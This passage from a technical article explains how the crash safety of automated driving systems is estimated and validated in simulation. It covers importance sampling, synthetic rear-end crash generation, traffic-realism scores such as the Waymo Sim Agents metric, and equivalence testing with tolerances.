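An error of this size can easily arise. If the true share of severe cut-ins is 0.003, a database of 1,000 cut-ins will contain at most one severe case about 20% of the time. A traffic model can supply the probabilities instead, but Rahmani and colleagues point out that rule-based models have difficulty reproducing how widely individual drivers differ. Severe cut-ins depend on unusual drivers, so their probability is among the hardest for such a model to estimate correctly.

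A poor choice of q can also make the estimate unreliable. Suppose a vehicle sometimes crashes in a type of scenario that has a natural probability of 0.01, but the developer thought the scenario harmless and simulates it with a probability of 0.0001. Each crash there has a weight of 100, the same as 20,000 crashes in severe cut-ins combined. In 10,000 runs the scenario occurs about once, so the estimate will be far too low or far too high, depending on whether that run ends in a crash.

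### Dense reinforcement learning

A longer drive contains many decisions by many drivers, and its weight is the product of the ratios p / q for all the decisions whose probabilities the developer has changed. A thousand decisions with a ratio of 0.99 each give a weight of about 0.00004, while another drive may get a very large weight, so a few drives can dominate the estimate.

Feng and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem with an environment in which the surrounding drivers behave naturally most of the time and only occasionally act adversarially. The likelihood ratio is 1 wherever they behave naturally. Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2023) note in *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* that this method reduces the test distance without biasing the result, but still requires a substantial number of simulated miles.

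In 2023 Feng and colleagues published a successor in *Nature*, dense reinforcement learning. A neural network learns when a surrounding driver should make a dangerous manoeuvre and with what probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly at this because the few moments of a drive that bear on a crash get lost among the many that don't. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They still had the natural probability of each manoeuvre, so they could use weights to correct the final estimate. They tested a real automated car on physical tracks among simulated vehicles and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with natural driving.

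That speed-up comes from choosing q well, so the result still depends on p. Also in 2023, Yan and colleagues published NeuralNDE, a learned traffic model that addresses p. According to Song and colleagues, its designers wanted features of the simulated traffic, such as speeds, distances and yielding at roundabouts, to follow their real distributions.

Wu (2026) argues in *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, that the shortage of emergencies in recorded driving can also make simulated crashes differ from real ones in severity. A simulation could then produce a roughly accurate crash rate but inaccurate injury estimates.

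### Building crashes from two incomplete records

Wu's thesis starts from records of crashes and near-crashes rather than from simulated traffic. It covers rear-end crashes, which made up 27.8% of American car crashes in 2020. These crashes are comparatively simple, since the two vehicles move along one line and the car in front hardly reacts to the one behind.

No single source covers the full range from a light bump to a fatal impact:

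| Source | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| SHRP2 | Everyday driving of more than 3,300 instrumented American cars, 2010–2013 | Severe crashes, apart from a few |
| CISS | American crashes after which at least one vehicle needed towing, some with speeds from the cars' own recorders | Mild crashes, and usually data from both cars |
| GIDAS-PCM | German injury crashes, with the last five seconds reconstructed by experts | Mild crashes, and certainty about how the drivers moved |

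The bias matters when someone uses the data to test a system. Suppose 80% of the crashes in a database are severe and 20% are mild, while the real proportions are the reverse. A braking system avoids half of the severe crashes and 90% of the mild ones. Without weighting, the estimate is that it avoids 58% of crashes. The correction, as in importance sampling, is to weight each type of crash by its real share divided by its share in the database. A severe crash gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and a mild one 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which gives a corrected estimate of 82%.

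Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. **Describe each crash with twelve numbers.** Six describe the speed of the car in front as up to three straight lines. The rest cover the starting distance and the following driver's speed, braking, time gap, glances away from the road and any mistaken start from standstill.
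2. **Combine and reweight the sources.** For each case drawn from a reference distribution, software finds the most similar recorded crashes and divides one unit of weight among them. The usual method sorts crashes into bins, but it breaks down when a bin that should contain crashes has none.
3. **Fit distributions and draw new cases.** The researchers sorted the crashes into groups, such as those in which both cars were standing at first, and fitted each group separately.
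4. **Simulate.** A driver model controls the car behind. The researchers kept 5,000 runs in which the crash came about five seconds after the start, as in the data.
5. **Reweight again.** Keeping only those runs distorts the proportions, so an algorithm adjusts the weights to match one parameter after another and repeats the cycle up to 100 times.

Wu and colleagues used recordings to model the front car. Earlier work had usually assumed that this car braked at a constant rate, but in the SHRP2 and CISS data it often drove steadily or stood still for up to five seconds before the crash, or braked hard and then gently. The driver model for the car behind combines a version of the IDM with a model of emergency braking. Wu and colleagues had to add one odd behaviour to it because in about 9% of crashes, after weighting, both cars are stationary and the one behind starts moving and hits the one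 in front.

The researchers then used 61 statistical tests to compare the synthetic crashes with the reference data. Two showed a significant difference. About three would be expected by chance, but Wu and colleagues traced these two to their driver model, which cannot accelerate as aggressively as some real drivers. As a result, when both cars start from standstill, the set contains too few crashes that begin with a short gap. Crashes from standstill are 16% of the total. The other 59 tests are only limited evidence that the synthetic crashes match the reference data, because the final reweighting had matched the same distributions, and because the absence of a significant difference does not show that two sets are close enough. Wu takes up this last problem in the thesis's later papers.

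The comparison of severity is more informative because the final reweighting did not match severity directly. Severity here is the change in the front car's speed caused by the impact. It reaches 13.8 m/s in the synthetic crashes, compared with a maximum of 7.4 m/s in SHRP2. The synthetic distribution did not differ significantly from the reference, which had only 130 cases.

The proportion of severe crashes is uncertain despite the size of the dataset. Wu took the severity distribution from SHRP2, where the front-car data include 83 usable crashes, 20 of them severe. If those 83 were a random sample, the true share of severe crashes could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 35%, and drawing 5,000 synthetic crashes does not narrow that range. Most of the crashes with data on both cars are German (861, against 37 from SHRP2), so the researchers had to assume that rear-end crashes happen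 in much the same way in Germany and the United States. In 15% of the combined cases, the car behind starts at exactly 50 km/h, probably because the experts who reconstructed the crash assumed it was driving at the speed limit.

A developer can replace the following driver with an ADS and compute the weighted share of crashes it avoids. Multiplying the remaining share by the human rear-end crash rate estimates how often rear-end crashes would still happen. Every scenario in the set begins with a conflict that ended in a crash for a human driver, so the estimate leaves out crashes that the ADS would cause where a human would not have crashed.

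## Measuring how closely simulated traffic matches recordings

A crash estimate from simulated traffic is only useful if that traffic resembles real traffic. Engineers can compare the two at the level of whole roads, single vehicles or encounters between road users. A simulator can match real traffic well at one level and poorly at another. An engineer timing traffic lights needs the right number of cars, while a developer testing a right turn needs cars and pedestrians that meet at realistic speeds and distances.

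### Whole roads

Traffic engineers compare flow (vehicles per hour), density (vehicles per kilometre) and travel time. For flow they often use the GEH statistic, named after the British traffic planner Geoffrey E. Havers. With M simulated and C counted vehicles per hour,

GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

If the simulator sends 660 vehicles an hour along a road where detectors counted 600, the GEH is √(2 × 60² / 1,260) = 2.4. Under a common rule, values below 5 are acceptable, so the road passes.

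The formula tolerates larger percentage errors on quiet roads. A 10% excess gives 0.8 on a road with 60 vehicles an hour and 7.6 on one with 6,000. The result also depends on the counting period, since 165 simulated vehicles against 150 recorded ones in a quarter of an hour gives only 1.2. The usual limit therefore applies to hourly flows.

A simulation can match the recorded flow but have the wrong speed and density. At 50 km/h, 600 vehicles an hour means 12 vehicles per kilometre, and each takes 72 seconds to cover that kilometre. At 10 km/h, the same flow is a queue of 60 vehicles per kilometre, and each takes six minutes. Comparing density or travel time as well would reveal the difference. But all three measures can match even if every simulated car takes the same line through a junction, as cars did in the simulators that Weber and colleagues tried.

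### Single vehicles

For a single vehicle, engineers often use the average displacement error, which is the distance between the simulated and recorded positions, averaged over time. They can calculate a speed error in the same way. If a simulated car copies the recorded one half a second late at a steady 15 m/s, its displacement error is 7.5 metres but its speed error is zero. A car that drives beside the recorded position in the wrong lane has a displacement error of only 3.5 metres, but it would affect a cyclist in that lane far more.

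The recording also contains only one of several possible futures. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) shows three simulations of one junction from the same starting scene. A car approaching a yellow light stops in one and drives through in the other two.

Suppose such a car is travelling at 15 m/s. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it stops after 37.5 metres, and if it drives on, it covers 120 metres in eight seconds. The two paths are about 30 metres apart on average over that time, so a simulation in which the car stops when the real driver went on has a large error, even though stopping is ordinary behaviour. If drivers choose each option half the time, the single path with the smallest average squared error lies midway between the two. After five seconds, a car on that path would be moving through the junction at 7.5 m/s, which neither kind of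 driver does.

Researchers can instead simulate several futures and score only the one closest to the recording, a measure called minADE. This allows for drivers making different choices, but a model that simulates 32 futures can score well even if 31 of them are unrealistic.

### Encounters between road users

A safety test depends most on how road users interact, so engineers compare time to collision (TTC), post-encroachment time (PET), the gaps that drivers accept and how often they brake hard. They compare whole distributions because a simulation isn't expected to reproduce individual near misses at the exact times they were recorded.

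One measure of the difference between two distributions is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, apply to speeds, turning rates and distances between road users. If p and q are the shares of recorded and simulated cases in each range of values, and m is the average of the two, then

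distance = √([Σ p ln(p/m) + Σ q ln(q/m)] / 2)

Identical distributions have a distance of zero. The following example uses invented PET values.

| PET | Recording | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 seconds | 39.9% | 49.9% | 40% |
| Over 3 seconds | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Distance from recording | | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Simulation B looks much closer to the recording, but it contains no near misses. An engineer using the traffic for safety tests should therefore also compare the number of very short PETs per hour. Comparing only percentages would not reveal that a simulator produces twice as many encounters of every kind. Comparing very short PETs also takes a lot of data, because a recording with 1,000 encounters would contain only about one PET under a second.

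### The Sim Agents score, step by step

The best-known public test of simulated road users is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023. It compares one recorded future with a distribution of simulated ones. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, describe the procedure:

1. **Simulate.** The simulator receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded motion. It then moves up to 128 road users, including the car that made the recording, through the next eight seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. It does this 32 times.
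2. **Measure.** For each road user, software calculates nine features. Four describe movement (speed, acceleration, turning rate and change in turning rate). Three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, TTC and whether there was a collision), and two relate to the map (distance to the road edge and whether the road user left the road).
3. **Build a distribution.** The software sorts the simulated values of each feature into bins. The share of values in a bin serves as its probability.
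4. **Look up what happened.** For each moment of the recording, the software finds the probability of the bin that contains the recorded value.
5. **Average over time.** It takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for each feature.
6. **Combine.** The final score is a weighted average over all features and scenes. Collisions and leaving the road count double.

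Suppose half of a car's simulated speeds lie between 10 and 12 m/s and an eighth between 8 and 10 m/s. The real car drove at 11 m/s at two moments and 9 m/s at a third. The simulated probabilities of the ranges containing these speeds are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.125, and their geometric mean is 0.31. The low probability at the third moment pulls the result well below 0.5.

Montali and colleagues treat time steps as independent, so a simulated car loses no points for braking a second later than the real one. For the same reason, even an exact copy of the recording scores less than 1.

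| Simulated road users | Score (corrected 2023 version) |
|---|---|
| Move at random | 0.155 |
| Keep their speed and direction | 0.287 |
| Follow the likeliest prediction of the Wayformer model, updated twice a second | 0.575 |
| Follow MVTE, the best 2023 entry | 0.645 |
| Copy the recording 32 times | 0.722 |

The score separates crude models from good ones, but some features contribute little to that separation. On time to collision (TTC) alone, random movement scored 0.734 and MVTE scored 0.832. Random movement probably does well because road users are usually not on a collision course.

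### Scores from different years

Waymo has changed the calculation several times. *Sim Agents (v0)* keeps results from before 5 December 2023 on a separate leaderboard, because Waymo then corrected how it detects collisions and road departures. The 2024 edition of *Sim Agents* smooths the estimates of speed and acceleration, uses rounded instead of rectangular vehicle outlines, fixes the handling of roads that cross on bridges, and uses new bins. The current edition adds red-light violations and calculates TTC for vehicles only.

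Such changes had a large effect on the scores of the method that won in 2023. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) reports a score of 0.517 under the original rules. Its MVTE variant scores 0.645 after the first correction and 0.730 under the 2024 version. Most of this rise comes from the changed calculation, not from better simulated traffic.

Scores from the 2024 and 2025 versions are therefore not directly comparable either, but Lu and colleagues list both in one table. Two older models, TrafficBots v1.5 (0.699) and VBD (0.720), have exactly the scores that Liang reports for the 2024 version. The leaders in the table are SMART-R1 (0.7855), which Pei and colleagues fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and TrajTok (0.7852). Both scores come from the 2025 version, so part of their lead may come from the new calculation. To compare models fairly, a researcher has to score all of them again with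 one version of the public code.

According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not running a formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

### SUMO against trained models

Liang tested whether the rule-based simulator SUMO could compete on the 2024 version. Software converted Waymo's maps into SUMO's road networks and chose a route for each vehicle. Liang set some driver parameters from the first second of recorded motion and drew others at random. SUMO also needs the state of every traffic light at a junction. Liang estimated these states from the recorded lights and the cars' movements, then held them constant for the eight simulated seconds.

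SUMO cannot represent some of what the recordings contain, so Liang added rules by hand. For example, parked cars stay where they are, and a car just outside SUMO's network keeps its last speed and turning rate. The result therefore reflects these rules as well as SUMO.

| Method | Overall | Movement | Interaction | Map | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 0.445 | 0.805 | 0.857 | 1.5 m |
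| MVTE | 0.730 | 0.450 | 0.771 | 0.838 | 1.7 m |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 0.699 | 0.430 | 0.711 | 0.836 | 1.9 m |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.329 | 0.715 | 0.759 | 5.8 m |

Liang calculates that SUMO, which has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, reached 86.9% of the score of SMART, a token model with about 8 million parameters. SUMO did worst on movement but slightly better than TrafficBots on interaction.

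That percentage overstates how closely SUMO matches the recordings, because even random movement scores well above zero. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) used the 2024 version on 1,000 random scenes and found scores of 0.41 for random movement and 0.80 for the recording itself. If these values also hold roughly for Liang's scenes, SUMO's score is about 62% of the way from random movement to the recording, and SMART's is about 87%.

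Rahmani and colleagues list stability over long runs as one requirement for traffic simulation. Liang ran three simulators for 60 seconds. Waymo's clips last only nine seconds, so Liang had no recordings long enough to compare with the runs and counted collisions and road departures instead.

| Method | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 25.07% | 15.26% |
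| SUMO | 0.47% | 0.73% |

TrafficBots became unstable, and in one scene a car drifted off the road after about 30 seconds and never returned. SMART had the fewest collisions, but in one scene several of its left-turning cars failed to yield to oncoming traffic and crashed about 50 seconds into the run. SUMO's rates are low partly because its rules keep drivers in their lanes and at a safe distance. Montali and colleagues point out that a simulator can reduce its collision rate to zero by keeping all road users still.

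### What a high score leaves out

Log replay, in which simulated road users copy the recording, had the highest score in the 2023 results. The score therefore cannot show whether simulated drivers would respond sensibly if an ADS did something the recorded driver did not do.

Entrants also control the car that made the recording, and its score depends on how well it imitates the recorded driving. The scene does not have to include anything unexpected. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with driving software that the entrants do not control, which would be closer to what a developer needs.

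Reacting more often can lower the score. When Wayformer updated its predictions ten times a second instead of twice, its score fell from 0.575 to 0.338 because its errors accumulated faster. Another entry, MTR+++, scored 0.608 although it planned only once every two seconds. At 15 m/s a car travels 30 metres in that time, so a simulated driver could run into a braking car before making a new plan. Waymo's 2024 rules require at least one update per second, but at the same speed a car can still travel up to 15 metres between updates.

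The official realism score covers only selected road users whose recorded paths are long enough. Wang and colleagues counted collisions, road departures and signal violations among all moving road users, on a random 2% of Waymo's validation scenes. Their signal violations include cars that stay stopped at a green light.

| Traffic | Realism score (2025 version) | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with a road departure | Scenes with a signal violation |
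|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | – | 5.2% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| SMART | 0.763 | 15.1% | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| CAT-K | 0.765 | 15.7% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 0.719 | 10.8% | 16.6% | 26.6% |

CAT-K and SMART score well, yet their simulated traffic has collisions in about three times as many scenes as the recordings do. Wang and colleagues developed CRAFT, an additional model that steers CAT-K away from abnormal behaviour. To train it, they simulated 15,000 starting scenes 32 times each with CAT-K and used software to label every half-second of movement. About 13% of the labels were negative, marking collisions, road departures, signal violations, unexplained stops, driving the wrong way or jerking back and forth.

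CRAFT reduced all three kinds of violation but lowered the realism score. Wang and colleagues argue that the score favours copying the recording even where the copied behaviour makes no sense in the simulation. A loss of variety among the simulated futures probably also lowered the score. With CAT-K alone, the average displacement error was 3.9 metres and the error of the closest future was 2.0 metres. With CRAFT these were 3.5 and 3.3 metres, so the 32 futures must have become much more alike. Traffic that breaks fewer rules but always unfolds in nearly the same way is less useful for finding failures, so a likelihood score should penalise it.

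### Whether the score predicts how a planner fares

Developers use simulated traffic to judge driving software, so they would like a realistic simulator to rank two planners in the same order as real traffic would. Distelzweig and colleagues tested planners in several kinds of simulated traffic. A planner scored zero for a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal. Otherwise it scored up to 100 for comfort and keeping to its lane.

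The table compares two planners on the 1,000 random scenes. PDM is rule-based and picks the best of 15 candidate paths. The other planner learned by self-play.

| Surrounding traffic | Realism score (2024 version) | PDM | Self-play planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rule-based) | 0.67 | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Aggressive drivers | 0.69 | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Normal drivers | 0.70 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| Cautious drivers | 0.68 | 47.7 | 52.3 |
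| SMART | 0.74 | 61.1 | 56.8 |

The first four kinds of traffic have nearly equal realism scores, but PDM wins among IDM drivers and loses among the other three. On 1,000 scenes chosen for difficult interactions, PDM scored 24.1 among IDM drivers and 8.4 among cautious ones, although the two kinds of drivers had realism scores of 0.67 and 0.68. PDM cannot change lanes, so slow drivers in front of it often keep it from reaching its goal. A realism score averages over many features, so it can fail to reflect the one that decides a particular planner's result.

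Distelzweig and colleagues had no data from real drives with these planners, so their results can't show which traffic gives the right ranking. Their simulator has no traffic lights or stop signs, and its pedestrians and cyclists only repeat their recorded paths. The results do show that a small difference in realism scores is a weak reason to trust one simulator's ranking over another's.

### Recordings are imperfect yardsticks

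The recordings in Wang and colleagues' table show a collision in 5.2% of scenes, about one for every three minutes of traffic. Real crashes are far rarer, so nearly all of these must be errors, such as two tracked outlines that overlap when the real cars did not touch. The 5.2% figure is therefore not an exact target for a simulator. The 20.7% of scenes with signal violations are also partly errors. According to Liang, the recording car's cameras capture only the lights that face its own approach, and software sometimes misreads those. In one scene, the data show a red light for two seconds while cars drive through it.

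Small tracking errors have a large effect on acceleration, which depends on three successive positions:

acceleration = (next position − 2 × present position + previous position) / (time step)²

When acceleration is calculated from three successive positions 0.1 seconds apart, an error of 5 centimetres in the middle position changes the result by 10 m/s², as much as a full emergency stop. If an engineer smooths only the recorded paths or only the simulated ones, a comparison of hard braking will mostly measure the effect of the smoothing.

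Road users also appear and disappear during a recording. *ScenarioNet* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) marks when each object was visible and removes it from replays the rest of the time. In a scene that Wang and colleagues describe, a car slows down, probably for something the recording car could not see, and leaves the data after about four seconds. The car simulated with CAT-K copied the slowdown, stopped in the middle of an empty road and received a realism score of 0.612. The car simulated with CRAFT kept driving and scored only 0.510. Waymo's rules also exclude anyone who appears after the simulation starts, so the score doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

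Recordings represent only the places where they were made. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model on recordings from Boston and ran it on roads in Singapore, where people drive on the left. The model reached its goal in 42% of cases and had a realism score of 0.679 against Singapore recordings. After further training by self-play on Singapore's map, it reached its goal in more than 90% of cases and its realism score rose to about 0.765. The researchers needed the Singapore recordings to measure both the poor match and the improvement.

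Waymo's dataset has 576,012 scenes of 9.1 seconds, or 1,456 hours in total. The scenes overlap, so they contain less independent traffic than that. Waymo cut them from 103,354 selected segments of 20 seconds, which come to 574 hours. At 25 miles per hour, the recording cars would have covered about 14,000 miles in that time. Even with 50 other vehicles around each recording car, the expected number of reported injuries would be less than one at the American rate of 77 per 100 million miles.

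The dataset therefore cannot show how or how often simulated traffic should crash. Several entrants in the 2023 challenge programmed their simulators to avoid or discard futures with collisions, which hardly lowers their scores when the recordings contain so few. Montali and colleagues warn that this removes distracted drivers from the traffic. It can also delete collisions that the vehicle under test caused, which makes the vehicle look safer than it is.

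## Deciding whether the match is close enough

Simulated traffic always differs somewhat from recordings, so a developer has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore. Many researchers use a significance test. They assume that the simulated and recorded data come from the same distribution, calculate the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and call the difference significant if that probability is below 5%.

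The outcome depends heavily on the number of cases, and a developer can make the test easier to pass by collecting less data. Suppose impact speeds in rear-end crashes have a standard deviation of 10 km/h. With 25 recorded and 25 simulated crashes, the two means must differ by about 5.5 km/h to be significantly different. A simulator whose impact speeds are really 4 km/h too low would pass about 70% of the time. With 20,000 crashes in each set, a difference of 0.2 km/h is significant, although it would hardly matter in practice.

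The 59 tests that found no significant difference in Wu's synthetic rear-end crashes also have this weakness. The last two papers in Wu's thesis use equivalence testing instead of significance testing, so the developer has to show that the difference is small.

### The region of practical equivalence

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Choose measures that matter for the intended use.** For an emergency braking system, these include how hard the car in front brakes, while its sideways position matters little. Each extra measure gives a good synthetic set another chance to fail for an irrelevant reason.
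2. **Fix the largest tolerable difference beforehand.** The range of differences too small to matter is the region of practical equivalence, or ROPE.
3. **Estimate the difference with its uncertainty.** In the Bayesian version, the data yield a probability for every possible size of the difference. The 95% highest density interval is the shortest range that contains 95% of that probability.
4. **Compare the interval with the region.** If the whole interval lies inside, the sets are equivalent for this measure. If it lies wholly outside, they are not equivalent. If it is partly inside, the result is undecided.

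Kruschke (2018) set out this decision rule for psychologists in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values*. The table applies it to the difference in mean impact speed, with a tolerance of ±1 km/h.

| 95% interval (km/h) | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.7 | Significant | Equivalent |
| −3 to 3 | Not significant | Undecided |
| 1.4 to 2.0 | Significant | Not equivalent |

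The first interval excludes zero, so the simulator almost certainly has some error, but the error is below 1 km/h. The second interval includes zero, but also errors three times the tolerance. With the standard deviation of 10 km/h, an interval as narrow as the first requires about 8,500 crashes in each set, while 85 crashes per set produce the second.

Simulating more crashes would not settle the second case. With 85 recorded crashes, the interval would still extend about 2.1 km/h either side of the estimate, however many crashes were simulated. Even if the two means were identical, the developer would need about 385 recorded crashes to fit the interval inside the tolerance.

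*The HDI + ROPE Decision Rule Is Logically Incoherent*, a paper from the University of California, Irvine, criticizes the rule and argues for a repaired version. One known weakness of highest density intervals is that they depend on the scale, so an analyst who works with the logarithm of speed instead of speed may reach a different conclusion when the interval ends close to the tolerance.

### A first trial on rear-end crashes

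In *Practical Equivalence Testing and Its Application in Synthetic Pre-Crash Scenario Validation*, Wu, Sander and colleagues (2025) compared the 5,000 synthetic American crashes from Wu's earlier work with 866 German crashes from the GIDAS-PCM database, using the synthetic set as the reference. The German database contains only crashes with injuries, so they first reweighted the synthetic set to imitate that selection.

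The comparison used four measures. The first is the front car's speed change, the same measure of severity as before. The second, the no-return time, is how long before impact the following car had its last chance to avoid the crash by braking at 9 m/s². The other two are each car's hardest braking. For most measures, the comparison used the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 for identical sets and at most 1. It also used ratios, such as the share of severe crashes in the German set divided by the share in the reference.

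| Measure | What they compared | 95% interval | Tolerance | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed change | Difference in means (m/s) | −0.11 to 0.27 | −1 to 1 | Yes |
| | Largest gap | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.05 | No |
| | Ratio of severe shares | 0.91 to 1.06 | 0.95 to 1.05 | No |
| No-return time | Largest gap | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.10 | Yes |
| | Ratio of shares at 1 second or more | 0.68 to 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.10 | No |
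| Front car's braking | Largest gap | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0 to 0.15 | Yes |
| | Ratio of shares without braking | 0.81 to 1.02 | 0.80 to 1.20 | Yes |
| Following car's braking | Largest gap | 0.13 to 0.22 | 0 to 0.15 | No |
| | Ratio of shares without braking | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 1.20 | No |

A measure passed only if all its intervals lay within their tolerances, and only the front car's braking did. A significance test had found a clear difference in that braking but none in the speed change, which failed the tolerance check. Wu and colleagues concluded that the two datasets were not practically equivalent.

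That conclusion is stronger than the intervals support. All five failing intervals overlap their tolerances, so all five are undecided under Kruschke's three-way rule. The researchers' version of the rule has no undecided category, and they called their tolerances purely illustrative.

### A trial for one braking system

The second paper, *Practical validation of synthetic pre-crash scenarios* (Wu, Sander and colleagues, 2026), sets its tolerances according to how the crashes will be used, which is to estimate how many injuries an automatic emergency braking system prevents. It replaces the speed change with the front driver's risk of at least a moderate injury and keeps the other three measures.

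They divided the range of each measure into five bins, each with 20% of the reference crashes, and then simulated the reference crashes again with the braking system switched on. Of 200 crashes, 41 still happened. They weighted each bin by roughly the average injury risk that remained in it divided by 2%, so errors count most where the braking system leaves the most injury risk.

In the paper's illustration, a synthetic set has 26% of its cases in one bin instead of 20%. That is 30% too many, which a weight of 0.8 reduces to 0.24. Another bin has 20% too few cases, which a weight of 0.2 reduces to 0.04. The first score is the largest weighted error in any bin, with a tolerance of 0.10. The second adds up the weighted differences in share over all bins, with a tolerance of 0.05.

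The reference was a random sample of 200 from the 5,000 synthetic crashes, about the size of a realistic crash dataset. The researchers compared three sets with it:

- **The 866 German crashes as they are.**
- **The same German crashes, weighted** so that their injury risks matched those of the reference.
- **7,888 crashes from a driver model** called the Stochastic Cognitive Model, which BMW and partners have developed since 2014. The researchers replayed each of the 5,000 synthetic crashes 2,000 times, with the model driving the car behind.

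The table shows the 95% intervals for the first score, which should stay below 0.10.

| Measure | German, unweighted | German, weighted | Driver model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury risk | 0.48 to 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0.26 to 0.41 |
| No-return time | 0.30 to 0.39 | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Front car's braking | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.22 to 0.30 |
| Following car's braking | 0.07 to 0.17 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.21 to 0.34 |

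Only the weighted German set passed on both scores for every measure. The unweighted set failed mainly because it contains too many severe crashes, as one would expect from a database of injuries. The weighted set passed on injury risk partly because the researchers had chosen the weights to match that measure. Its passes on the other three measures are better evidence, but they are not independent, because Wu had used German crashes from the same database to build the synthetic set. The result shows that two related datasets agree, but not that either one matches crashes on American roads.

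The driver model's set had too few severe crashes and too many in which the front car braked hard. About 0.08% of the 10 million runs ended in a crash, and 4,349 of the 5,000 original crashes never recurred, so they dropped out of the set. If a situation leads to a crash once in 10,000 runs on average, there is an 82% chance that 2,000 runs will produce no crash. Situations in which the front car brakes hard lead to crashes more often, so more of them stay in the set. Wu and colleagues therefore suspect that they ran too few simulations, but they can't rule out a fault in the driver model.

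Both papers test each measure separately, so a set could pass with the right share of severe crashes and the right share of hard braking even if the hard braking occurred in the wrong crashes.

### Working back from the verdict

A tolerance should follow from how far the traffic can be wrong before the verdict on the vehicle under test changes. Take the earlier example of a braking system that avoids 50% of severe crashes and 90% of mild ones, and suppose it must avoid at least 80% overall. If s is the share of severe crashes, it avoids

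0.5s + 0.9(1 − s) = 0.9 − 0.4s

Severe crashes make up 20% of the synthetic set, so the system avoids 82% of all crashes and passes. It would fail if the real share of severe crashes were above 25%, so the synthetic share can be at most 5 percentage points too low. A better system that avoids 75% of severe crashes would pass at any real share up to 67%, so the synthetic share could be 47 points too low without changing the result.

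Wu's severity estimate rests on 83 American crashes, which are compatible with a severe share anywhere from about 15% to 35%. That range leaves the verdict on the first system undecided but does not change the verdict on the second.

The location of an error matters as well as its size. Wu gives the example of two synthetic sets compared with a reference by the time to collision when the driver starts to brake. The largest gap is 0.1 for both, but it lies among urgent situations in one set and relaxed ones in the other. Only the first set is likely to distort a test of emergency braking. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain for perception tests, likewise requires developers to check whether they can measure the gap between simulation and reality and whether that gap affects the test's conclusions.

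### Good enough to rank, too poor to count injuries

The same synthetic set can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Suppose its crashes are too mild, so that the front car's speed change is always 3 m/s too low. A developer uses it to compare braking systems A and B. Wu and colleagues calculate the risk of at least a moderate injury from the speed change Δv, in m/s, as

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(6.1818 − 0.3315Δv))

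| | Real speed change | Real injuries per 1,000 crashes | Synthetic speed change | Synthetic injuries per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8 m/s | 28 | 5 m/s | 11 |
| System B | 6 m/s | 15 | 3 m/s | 6 |

The synthetic set correctly ranks B above A and gets the ratio of their injuries about right, but it underestimates the injuries with either system by a factor of about 2.7. The match is therefore close enough for a developer choosing between A and B, but not for an insurer forecasting claims.

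Ranking is not always the easier task, though. Suppose system C avoids every mild crash and no severe ones, while D avoids 70% of mild crashes and 90% of severe ones. C avoids more crashes in total when fewer than 25% of them are severe, and D avoids more when the share is higher. If 20% of crashes in the synthetic set are severe but 40% of real ones are, C ranks first on the synthetic set even though D would avoid more real crashes.

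### Choosing the tolerance after seeing the result

If validity depends on the purpose, a developer can also choose a purpose, a measure and a tolerance that the data happen to satisfy. With the 2025 results, a developer could have claimed a pass by reporting only the mean speed change, or by widening the tolerance for the largest gap from 0.05 to 0.07 and for the severe shares from 5% to 10%. Wu and colleagues say that they set strict limits on speed change to bring out the conflict with the significance test, and that looser limits would probably suit practical use.

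Wu's main remedy is to write down the measures, the tolerances, the rule for combining them and the reasons for each before the test, though experts still have to judge which measures count. When there are many measures, even a good set will probably fail on one of them. Wu suggests lowering the required probability, for example from 95%, rather than widening the tolerances, so that the meaning of "close enough" stays the same.

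Another remedy is to publish the result for a range of tolerances so that readers can apply their own. *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point ("Null") Hypothesis* quotes this advice for cases where the interval ends near the limit.

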